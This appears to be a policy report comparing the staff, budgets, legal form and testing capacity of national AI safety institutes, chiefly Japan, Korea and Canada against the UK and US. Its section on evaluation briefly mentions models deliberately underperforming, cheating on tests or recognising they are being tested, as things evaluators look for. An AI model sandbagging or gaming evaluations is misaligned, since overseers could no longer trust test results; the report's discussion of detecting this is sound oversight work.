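# Technical capacity of smaller national AI safety institutes outside the US and UK

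## What a national AI safety institute does and what using a disclosure requires

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for a government, usually without power to regulate. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the earliest institutes sat inside government, hired mainly technical staff, and focused on the safety of the most capable models rather than on AI policy in general. Most of their work involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might measure how well a model finds flaws in software, another how easily a user can get around its safeguards through conversation. Institutes also research testing methods, write guidance, and represent their governments in international technical talks.

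Britain created the first national AI safety institute. The government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The body was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (hereafter "the UK institute"). The United States also announced its institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ("the US centre"). Japan followed in February 2024, and in May Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. Canada and South Korea opened theirs late that year. France began with an evaluation programme run by two research bodies and now has a national institute, INESIA. India announced one in January 2025. When CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) surveyed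 the field, neither Australia nor Kenya had committed to creating an institute, though Kenya was already a member of the network. By July 2026 Australia had an institute that was contributing to international guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Germany decided to create an institute only in June 2026.

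Governments agreed on the idea of an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named research, testing, guidance and inclusion as areas of common work. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The ten members are unchanged and do not include India.

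None of this makes an institute a regulator, which can order a company to hand over information and punish it for refusing. Within the network, only the EU AI Office has that kind of authority. It can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024). The other institutes can only ask developers to cooperate. At Bletchley, eight large developers agreed to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but The Logic reported that the institute then had trouble getting access to them. It still has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

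Araujo and colleagues thought that staying out of regulation helped the first institutes move quickly and avoid a good deal of politics. But it also means that an institute mainly produces advice and works mainly from whatever developers choose to provide. That matters more in Japan or Canada than in the United States, because Japan and Canada get most of the strongest models from companies abroad. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to develop tests and Japan to adopt them, since Japan had said its institute would do no research and development.

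### What developers disclose

A developer disclosure is information that a developer publishes, or gives to a government in confidence, about its models, tests, safeguards or incidents. In a safety framework, which is usually public, a company states which dangerous abilities it watches for and what it will do if a model acquires them. Developers also publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safety test results.

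The developer's confidential material is much more extensive than the system card. It includes full test reports, transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards, and error rates for the filters that screen questions and answers. Incident reports can be public or confidential, and a developer may publish a short account of a theft or a case of misuse but give the details only to the authorities. Access to the model itself is another source of information, since a tester can learn things that the developer never wrote down or never knew.

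The value of a confidential disclosure depends on how detailed it is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades disclosures about a company's internal tests. The least detailed only asserts the results. A fuller one adds the method, sample size and margin of error, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, which gives an outsider nothing to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and the US centre far more information about their safeguards, including design details and known weaknesses.

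Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a government could not rely on public documents alone. Published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing more would not by itself solve the problem, because much of the information needed is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret.

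### Levels of model access

"Access to the model" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The middle rows below use Charnock and colleagues' terms.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Question the released product, with its filters and usage limits | How the product treats ordinary users, but only after release and not what the model could do with the filters off |
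| Black-box, before release | Question the model early, ideally with filters off, its reasoning visible and a version that does not refuse | Whether a failure is a refusal or a real inability, and roughly how high the ability goes |
| Grey-box | Also train the model further on the tester's own data and see the probabilities behind each word | Tighter estimates from fewer runs, and abilities that ordinary questioning misses |
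| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Hidden abilities, hidden behaviours and possible deliberate underperformance |
| Weights in hand | Run the model on the tester's own machines for as long as needed | All of the above, without the developer's cooperation |

As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. The bottom row applies mainly to open-weight models, which anyone may download. A small institute has the same access to these models as a large one, but it lacks hardware and people.

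Using a disclosure also takes time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can usually find only the obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the number of testers stays constant, so that more days mean more expert hours. But staff numbers differ between institutes, and a team of four can do much less in 20 days than a team of 40. Confidential documents are also of little use to a team that has no time to read them.

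### From disclosure to decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer states in a system card that its new model gives no useful help with breaking into the controllers that run a city's water pumps. The evidence is that the model completed 3 of 60 test tasks. A national institute has to turn that statement into advice its government can act on.

The institute must first receive the material and protect it. The system card is public, but the 60 tasks and the transcripts are close to a manual for attackers. To get them, the institute needs either a signed agreement with the developer, vetted staff, encrypted transfer and a log of who opened what, or permission to read the files on the developer's premises. The institute must also keep its own tasks private from the developer, which could otherwise train on them and make them useless as a measure. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued in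 *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that current arrangements do a particularly poor job of protecting the evaluator's tests in this way.

Someone then has to read the disclosure, looking mainly for what is missing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists what any test report should state: its purpose, the method, the exact model version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. The reader checks, for example, whether the filters were on, how many tries the model got at each task, and who or what marked the answers. This step requires trained people and a contact at the company who will answer questions, but no equipment.

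Judging the method is harder. With 60 tasks, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 14%. If the filters were on, some of the 57 failures may have been refusals, which are weak evidence of what the model can do once someone gets around the filters. The number of attempts matters even more, because a real attacker can try ten times. If the model has a 5% chance of completing a given task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

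The test also does not directly measure what is claimed, because completing tasks alone is different from giving a person "useful help." To measure that help directly, a tester would compare people working with the model against people working without it. This requires a statistician and a specialist in industrial control systems, whom a small AI team is unlikely to have on staff.

Next the institute repeats the key test or, better, varies it. This requires access to the model, a computing budget, and a sealed-off environment where the model can attempt break-ins without touching anything real. The software is easier to obtain, since Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are both available for others to use. The institute does not have to rerun everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises INESIA's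 advice for evaluators short of resources, which is to ask which result would change the decision and to start with light tests. For the water pumps, the institute might run 15 of the tasks with the filters off, with ten tries each, and add a few new tasks the developer has never seen.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), covers much of how to test a model. It says testers should tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, keep full logs, and look for models that cheat or show signs of knowing they are under test. But it deals only with automated tests of models and leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, and comparisons of people with and without AI help, all of which bear on the water-pump claim. Because a faulty set-up can make a model perform below its real level,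 the guide also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, or with other published results, and investigate large differences. This is sensible engineering, but it can make an evaluation somewhat less independent, because a team without the experience to tell its own bug from a developer's false claim may settle every difference in the developer's favour.

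Reaching a finding requires less equipment, but the institute must be willing to state what it believes and how sure it is. It also needs terms of access that let it do so. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on their non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

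Finally, an institute that cannot order anyone to act has to get its finding to someone who can act on it, such as a minister, a cybersecurity agency, the water utility, or the developer, which can fix the model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends giving full details of a weakness to the developer, sensitive material to trusted governments under controls, and a safer summary to the public. This only works if the original agreement allows the institute to pass the material on and someone has decided who acts on which findings. Germany had not yet decided this when *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) listed, as an open question about the new institute, what should happen after researchers uncover a serious risk.

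### Independent use

To use a disclosure independently, an institute must understand it, check its main claims with its own tests, and be able to reach and report a different conclusion. An institute that can explain why a score of 3 out of 60 is weak evidence, but cannot run the model, meets only the first requirement. If it reruns the developer's tasks with the developer's settings and gets 4 out of 60, it has confirmed the score but learned little about whether the claim is true. If it switches off the filters and gets 22 out of 60, but has signed an agreement that stops it from telling anyone, it fails the third requirement.

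This standard is demanding but not extreme. It does not require an institute to check every sentence in a system card, employ people who could have built the model, or have proof that the developer is honest. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's statements. They say an auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels out of reach for anyone for now.

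There is still disagreement about how much of the work a small institute must do with its own staff. One view is that a country needs a full testing team at home, because only people who run tests themselves can tell when someone else's tests are wrong. Another is that small institutes should rely on larger partners and shared work, and assign their few specialists to questions nobody else will take up. A third is that they should work through developers and outside researchers, who already have the models and much of the skill.

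## Staff, budgets and legal form, country by country

Outside Britain and the United States, national AI safety institutes rely on small teams and seconded staff. Japan's has about 30 staff, Korea's opened with eight, and Canada's has about C$4.6 million a year for its central office and government-run projects. These figures are hard to compare because governments count staff and budgets differently. The conversions below use the exchange rates in an April 2026 Japanese government paper, 150 yen to the dollar and 200 yen to the pound, or about $1.33 to the pound. For the Canadian dollar, they use a rate of about 72 US cents.

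### Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate legal existence. It is by far the largest national institute. Asia Business Daily put its staff at about 130 in November 2024. By September 2025 it had more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, and was aiming for 300, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening Japan's own institute.

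The UK institute's annual budget is around $80 million, or £60 million, judging by ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It reports that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The Cabinet Office compares an annual US figure with a British budget of £100 million, but that is the sum the UK institute started with, not its annual budget.

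The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $11.0 million and describes a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, while NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would shrink from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, has used a figure of $15 million for the centre's operating budget. Both estimates of current funding are far below what Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs. He said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported.

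Staff numbers for the US centre are less certain. A paper from Japan's Cabinet Office lists about 30 people and a target of 80, and marks both figures as information from 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published a week earlier, puts the number at about 60. The larger number is the better guide to early 2026 because the Cabinet Office's figure is two years older, but it may already be too high. ABC News reported departures from the centre, which hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

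The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its reporting line may have changed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The US centre is closer in size to Japan's institute than to Britain's.

### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute has more published staff figures than most institutes, but they differ. In December 2025, its *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), a guide for recruits and secondees (employees lent for a fixed time by another ministry, institute or company), gave a staff of 35, of whom 20 worked full-time. The institute's status report of March 2026 gave about 30, including part-time staff. A week later the Cabinet Office counted 31, including people who also hold posts at other bodies. The institute may have lost a few people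 over the winter, or the counts may have used different rules for whom to include.

The recruitment guide lists part-time secondments of two or three days a week. If all 15 people who were not full-time in December worked on those terms, they would add the equivalent of six to nine full-time staff, for a total of 26 to 29. This estimate is generous because some of the 15 may have worked much less for the institute. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. Kenji Hiramoto, a deputy director, also headed a digital centre at the agency that hosts the institute.

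That agency is IPA, long known in English as the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute is a joint undertaking of 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies, including IPA. People who join its secretariat become IPA employees. A council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under the director reviews its projects.

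In the status report, the Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a virtual organisation whose participants work under different rules and systems for handling information. It acknowledges that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly and flexibly. Because the rules differ, a company about to hand over confidential test results will want to know whose rules protect the results and who can read them.

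For secondees from companies, IPA signs a contract with the employer and pays it a salary set on IPA's own scale. A full-time secondee returns to the company one day a month to report and to collect its views on what is needed. The company may also receive recent information the secondee has seen, unless a duty of confidentiality covers it, and may bid for the institute's contracts except those on which its own employee works. This is a sensible way to get experienced people, since limits on public-sector pay prevent the institute from matching private salaries. But a secondee from an AI developer would be in an awkward position if the institute were examining that developer or a competitor.

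Not all 31 people work on testing. In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and the use of AI in industry. Only the technology and security teams had technical checking of AI systems among their main tasks. If staff were spread evenly, those two teams had perhaps ten people, who also wrote guides and surveyed the field. By July the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed three teams, one of them for evaluation and research.

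The government wants to double the institute's staff quickly, and the Cabinet Office has asked other ministries for 13 secondees. Three would handle administration, one would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI. Five would work on guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance, on data quality and on certification. The other three would work on AI security and national security. None of these jobs consists mainly of testing frontier models. The researchers and engineers the institute is hiring separately would have to do that work.

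Funding for Japan's institute has grown much faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office lists 380 million yen (about $2.5 million) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A supplementary budget adds to the regular one during the year, so this sum may leave out ordinary running costs. For fiscal 2025, the supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen ($59 million), 23 times as much.

Most of the new activities on the Cabinet Office's list involve building tools rather than staffing a laboratory. They include methods for checking what models write in Japanese, and guidelines and tools for AI agents. AIST, a national research institute, gets a contract for research on robots that work alongside people. The list also includes studies of how to test frontier models before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

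*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), from the economy ministry (METI), shows how one project under this supplement is funded. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, the ministry grants it to IPA, and IPA pays private companies to do the work. By March 2027 the project should produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three datasets, a program for evaluating models, and a design for certifying AI systems. These products would be useful, but the contractors would keep most of the experience gained in making them.

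A supplementary budget also doesn't guarantee funding for the following year, so it is a poor basis for permanent jobs. The governing Liberal Democratic Party has called for regular operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still studying the proposal and a change in the law that would let it jointly supervise the institute.

### Korea

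South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Before the opening, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described a plan to start with ten ETRI employees and some secondees, and to add about 20 new people after 2025. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 with eight people from ETRI, and with plans for a staff of 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually.

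Those numbers are two years old and mostly targets, so they are weak evidence of the institute's size today. They do show that Korea aimed for an institute about as large as Japan's. The newspaper also reported that the tie to ETRI left the institute short of people for international work, and contrasted it with the UK institute, where annual salaries reportedly reached 200 million won (roughly $140,000).

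Being part of ETRI also has advantages, since a new institute can start work immediately with office space and staff who already know each other. On opening day, the institute became the hub of a consortium of 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies, each of which had said what it could contribute. The institute's headcount does not include these members' employees.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* now lists three research sections and a support section. The first research section covers policy, foreign partners and AI risks to national security. The second develops the safety framework, runs evaluations and builds the infrastructure for them. The third does more basic research. If the institute has reached 30 people and divides them equally among the three research sections, about ten work in the section that evaluates models.

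Funding for South Korea's institute rose sharply for 2026. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that the director, Kim Myung-joo, planned to use the increase to expand testing capacity and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations. That suggests a larger testing programme, but some of the extra money may buy outside help rather than staff.

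At the launch of the international network in 2024, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years, an average of $1.8 million a year, for research on the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes, according to the American trade association SIIA. This is a national pledge for research on one subject, not the institute's operating budget, and it may not pay for people who can test a frontier model's hacking ability.

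### Canada

Canada's institute is an office inside a ministry, with two research programmes attached. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, describes "a dedicated office" in the department that coordinates policy and international work. It does not give the office's headcount. An entry in the OECD's AI policy database, *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), listed the institute as active within the same department in July 2026.

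The government launched the institute with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. More than half of that goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academic work and receives C$27 million according to Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. The rest has to cover the office and the projects that the National Research Council, the government's research agency, runs for the institute:

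- C$50 million − C$27 million = C$23 million over five years
- C$23 million ÷ 5 = C$4.6 million a year, or about US$3.3 million

This average assumes that the government adds nothing to its initial investment and spends the money evenly, though new programmes usually spend less in their first year. The National Research Council may also contribute staff and equipment from its own budget. Still, C$4.6 million is a rough limit on what the institute can spend from its own funds. If a technical employee costs C$150,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for about 30 people and no projects.

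However, the department had started 13 projects with the National Research Council by late 2025. If the office has 12 people at C$150,000 each, figures assumed only to give a sense of scale, they would cost C$1.8 million. The projects would share the remaining C$2.8 million, or about C$215,000 each per year, which is enough for one or two researchers per project. The subjects include deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models, so only some of the researchers would be preparing to test frontier models.

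In the CIFAR programme, researchers propose their own questions, and CIFAR chooses among them with advice from a council that includes Canada's three national AI institutes, Mila, Amii and Vector. By the end of 2025 it had funded ten smaller projects and two larger ones, one about AI-generated material in the courts and the other about models that treat dialects unfairly. The programme is good value for Canada because it keeps well-known academics working on safety. But university researchers on two-year grants are not on call when a minister needs advice within days of a model's release. For that work the government has the office, the National Research Council's teams, and any informal help it can get from the academics.

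### Institutes assembled from existing bodies

France's institute, INESIA, links four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, and staff of the member bodies do its technical work. France's capacity is therefore larger than a count of people with INESIA in their job title would suggest, but far smaller than the total staff of ANSSI and Inria.

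Germany's institute has begun with a virtual phase that draws on staff at two agencies, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety. A ministry spokesperson reportedly said in early August that this core group was already at work, weeks before the government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

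The speed is attractive, but both agencies are regulators, and the institute is supposed to have no regulatory role. Interest groups have argued for a clear separation so that developers will trust the institute. A company might well hesitate to discuss a weakness with someone whose colleagues could open a case about it. Germany has not settled the institute's permanent legal form. Pralle and colleagues argue for a limited liability company under federal ownership, partly because it would allow flexibility on pay. Japan's experience with public-sector salaries suggests that the choice of legal form is a practical matter as well as a legal one.

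The annual budget of Singapore's institute is often given as S$10 million (US$7 million to US$8 million). Even if this figure is accurate, it does not show how much is for testing advanced models, since the centre had a research programme before it became the national institute and will spend some of the money on that. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community, while Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside government.

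Australia's institute is in the federal industry department. Before it existed, the national science agency funded research on synthetic content, and Australia and Canada co-led the network's work on that subject. India planned its institute as a hub for work at universities and other partners. Kenya joined the network without an institute, and India has an institute but is not a member, so membership is poor evidence of whether a country has a testing team.

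### Comparing the figures

| Institute | Host | Staff | Funding | US dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 200 (September 2025) | About eight times the US centre's $10m (November 2026) | About 80m |
| US centre | NIST, Department of Commerce | About 60 (March 2026) | $11.0m, with $28.0m requested for fiscal 2027 | 11m |
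| Japan | IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | 31, including shared posts (April 2026) | Supplements of 380m yen (fiscal 2024) and 8.8bn yen (fiscal 2025) | 2.5m, then 59m |
| Korea | ETRI | 8 at opening (November 2024), about 30 planned | Sharp rise for 2026; separate pledge of $7.2m over four years for synthetic-content research | 1.8m for that research |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | An office of unstated size | C$50m over five years | 7.2m, of which 3.3m is outside CIFAR |

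Dividing budgets by staff numbers can reveal misleading figures. The UK institute has about $400,000 per employee and the US centre about $180,000, which are plausible amounts for technical staff, computers, contracts and some grants. Japan's fiscal 2024 supplement comes to only $82,000 per person. That would hardly cover pay and offices, so other budgets, such as IPA's or those of the secondees' employers, presumably bore part of the cost.

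Japan's fiscal 2025 supplement is a one-off sum five times the US centre's annual budget and nearly three-quarters of what the UK institute spends in a year. Japan's safety institute has only about 30 people to manage it. That comes to $1.9 million per person, more than any institute could spend on its own employees, so contractors and partner institutes will have to do most of the work. They already do a good deal of it. Japan's Cabinet Office notes that NEC and other companies built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful text, and that the National Institute of Informatics prepared a dataset on Japanese-language safety. The safety institute released both under its own name.

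It is reasonable for a small institute to contract out some of its work, but someone on staff still has to specify that work, notice when a contractor's test is poor, and keep the tool running after the contract ends. Thirty people can manage a large programme of contracts or run a modest programme of tests, but they will struggle to do both. In its own assessment, the Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself, had not become a command centre for the national laboratories, and had ended up producing guides for companies because it was short of people and money.

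Grants similarly distort budget comparisons. Canada's C$10 million a year is about two-thirds of the US centre's $11 million, but less than a third if the CIFAR programme is excluded. Excluding it is a little unfair to Canada, since the US centre may also pay for outside research, but it gives a better idea of how much a government can direct towards a newly released model.

Staff and budget figures leave out some of an institute's resources. The UK institute has priority access to computing, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, and a small institute would have to buy or borrow it. But small institutes can call on people they do not employ, such as the members of Korea's consortium and academics in Canada.

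Japan's Cabinet Office expects its 13 secondees to arrive by about July 2026 and to stay for only one or two years. An official who takes several months to learn how to read an evaluation report and leaves after a year gives the institute perhaps half a year of skilled work. The replacement then has to learn from the start, with newer models.

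## The case for building a full testing team at home

A government that cannot test a model must rely on the developer or a friendly country's institute to tell it how the model behaves. Supporters of full testing teams at home consider this too risky, because people who have never run a test will often miss what is wrong with one. If a developer and the UK institute disagreed about a model, officials in a country without testers could only decide whom they trusted more. Japan is the clearest case of a government acting on this view, although its officials have planned a much smaller team than its prime minister requested.

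### Japan's targets

On 19 December 2025, a subcommittee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party issued an urgent proposal on the country's AI safety institute. The Cabinet Office reproduced the proposal in its April 2026 draft plan. The party wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The institute would at first test the models together with other public agencies and private bodies, and later with its own staff and research base. It would also learn to evaluate models for their use in cyberattacks and cyber defence.

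To get there, the party wanted the institute to measure itself against its British counterpart and grow quickly from 30 people to 60, with every ministry lending staff. It also wanted the institute to have stable annual grants and the freedom to pay Japanese and foreign specialists more than civil servants earn. The government had already accepted part of this. A week earlier, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the draft of Japan's first basic plan on AI called for doubling the staff "immediately". The Cabinet approved the plan on 23 December.

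Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went much further on the day of the party's proposal. She told the ministers for AI and for the economy to bring in people from industry, academia and every ministry and to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain, but she gave no deadline. "AI will dictate our national power," she said at the same meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*.

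The Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap sets deadlines but stops at 100 people, half that number. It plans for 60 people during fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by the end of fiscal 2028. That means adding 29 people in the first year and 20 in each of the next two. If the institute kept adding 20 a year after that, it would reach 200 in 2034, a size the UK institute had passed in 2025.

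Officials probably chose 100 because they thought they could hire that many, and treated 200 as an aspiration. Even the figure of 100 is provisional. The minutes of the April meeting, *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026), record that the Cabinet Office explained its draft and took questions from other ministries, but record no decision.

### Who the new people would be

In mid-February, the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for 13 secondees, mostly middle-ranking officials. The largest group, five people, would work on guidelines and certification. The institute would also get three new security staff and three new administrators.

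This is partly because ministries mostly have generalists to lend, while the institute recruits engineers and researchers separately. The party also saw secondments as a way to train AI specialists for the ministries. Even if all 13 arrive and nobody leaves, the institute will have 44 people and need to hire at least 16 more to reach 60.

The request also fits what the government wants from the institute. In Murakami's *JAI-Trust* presentation (2026), the director described the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. *Post Election Japan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a policy of adopting AI first and building trust through technical checks rather than bans. Guidelines and certification are central to such a policy.

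If a third of the institute's staff work on testing and security, roughly the share suggested by its team structure in March 2026, it will have 20 people doing that work when its total staff reaches 60, and 33 when it reaches 100. The UK institute had about 90 specialists in 2025. Experts and officials consulted on the Cabinet Office's draft raised a similar concern and advised setting priorities that fit the institute's resources and timetable.

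### Progress since April

The government has moved faster on money and plans than on hiring. In January the Cabinet Office responded to the Liberal Democratic Party's proposals in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. It planned to release the 8.8 billion yen supplement at the end of that month, and the economy ministry and IPA would rewrite the pay rules to allow higher and more flexible salaries. In May the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) again asked for higher pay, more secondments and secure funding, which suggests that much of this was unfinished.

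By then the government had a more urgent reason to act. In April Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model could independently find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software. Takaichi called the search for such flaws "a race against time", Jiji Press reported in *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026). In June the government published a draft revision of the basic plan that emphasised working with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The Cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July.

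It is unclear whether the institute has grown, since its July presentation gives no headcount. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of the non-profit AI Safety Tokyo, also puts the staff at about 30.

The test facility is also at an early stage, and the supplement's item on pre-release testing funds only a study. Under the Cabinet Office's draft, the institute would first build an evaluation environment with IPA and NICT, the national communications research institute. It would then test there whether new models could help someone cause serious harm, starting with products from companies that have signed a memorandum with the institute. Tests of agents and robots would follow. The roadmap's subjects include chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

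Anthropic signed such a memorandum in October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, it mainly covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. That list does not include early access to models, so the planned facility would need further agreements to do what the party wants.

### The argument from sovereignty

The Liberal Democratic Party bases its wider AI policy on "AI Sovereignty", which it defines as having enough control, operating ability and negotiating power to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company. The party wants Japan to choose a few areas, such as defence and critical infrastructure, where it can manage by itself, and to cooperate elsewhere, because it considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*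 (2026) describes a similarly open approach in the plan the Cabinet approved in July.

For testing, this is an argument about bargaining power. The party wants the government to be able to compare several models by the same criteria, so that it keeps a real choice among them and can credibly threaten to switch. The government is a large buyer, since it planned to give more than 100,000 officials access to its own AI platform from May 2026. Testers at home could also produce findings that foreign institutes lack, which Japan could trade for theirs.

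A more practical reason is that someone has to test models in Japanese and in the settings where Japanese companies will use them, such as a power grid or a care home. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese, and a foreign institute has little reason to test for this thoroughly. Japan also plans to build specialised AI for factories, hospitals and robots, often on top of general models, so a fault in a foreign model could spread to many Japanese products. The party's white paper acknowledges that Japan has yet to work out how to make sure those general models are safe.

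The national security argument is that allies have their own priorities. The Cabinet Office notes that the US centre now concentrates on American competitiveness and national security, including assessments of foreign models. It may do this well and still never check whether an American model has a weakness that matters mainly to Japan. An ally may also find a serious flaw and keep the details secret. The Mythos case only partly supports this argument. It shows that Japan needs people who understand AI-driven attacks, but a team in Tokyo could have tested the model only if Anthropic had let it.

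Japan's AI law provides the best reason for having testers at home. Article 16 lets the government investigate problems, ask companies for information and give them guidance. The Cabinet Office wants Japan's AI safety institute to provide technical support for these inquiries, which could concern deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, or unfair treatment in hiring and education. The party worries that in an emergency Japan would learn less than the United States, Europe or China, where governments have broader powers. It wants the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that refuse requests in bad faith.

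Penalties could make a company answer, but officials would still have to judge the answer. Suppose a company replies that its filter blocks 99% of requests for fake images of real people. Officials would need someone who can find out which requests the company tried, write new ones in Japanese, and see how many get through. Foreign institutes are unlikely to do this for a Japanese inquiry on short notice. The testers would not need early access, because the product is already on sale.

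Larger institutes also have supporters outside Japan, though often for different reasons. QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), a republished Australian opinion column, calls for spending up to A$100 million a year on Australia's institute, out of a federal budget of A$735 billion. It presents this mainly as a cheap way for Australia to lead a growing industry. In Korea, the institute's director planned to spend much of the 2026 budget increase on testing capacity, which is close to Japan's approach in practice. Canada instead committed more than half of its institute's funding to academic research, and France assembled its institute from existing bodies.

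### Pay, computing and access

Critics can point out that a small institute will struggle to hire the people it needs. The Japan AI Safety Institute blames its hiring difficulty on a shortage of AI specialists at home and abroad and on limits on civil service pay. But Britain has shown that a government can recruit top technical people for less than companies pay, an achievement Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit to the UK institute. Part of the attraction may be that its staff get to work on unreleased models, which Japan cannot yet promise.

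Salaries are also a small part of the money Japan has set aside. Koskinen estimates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs an employer about $60,000 a year including overheads, compared with $105,000 to $140,000 for an entry-level researcher in the United States. At the Japanese figure, 100 people would cost $6 million a year:

- 100 × $60,000 = $6 million
- 100 × $140,000 = $14 million

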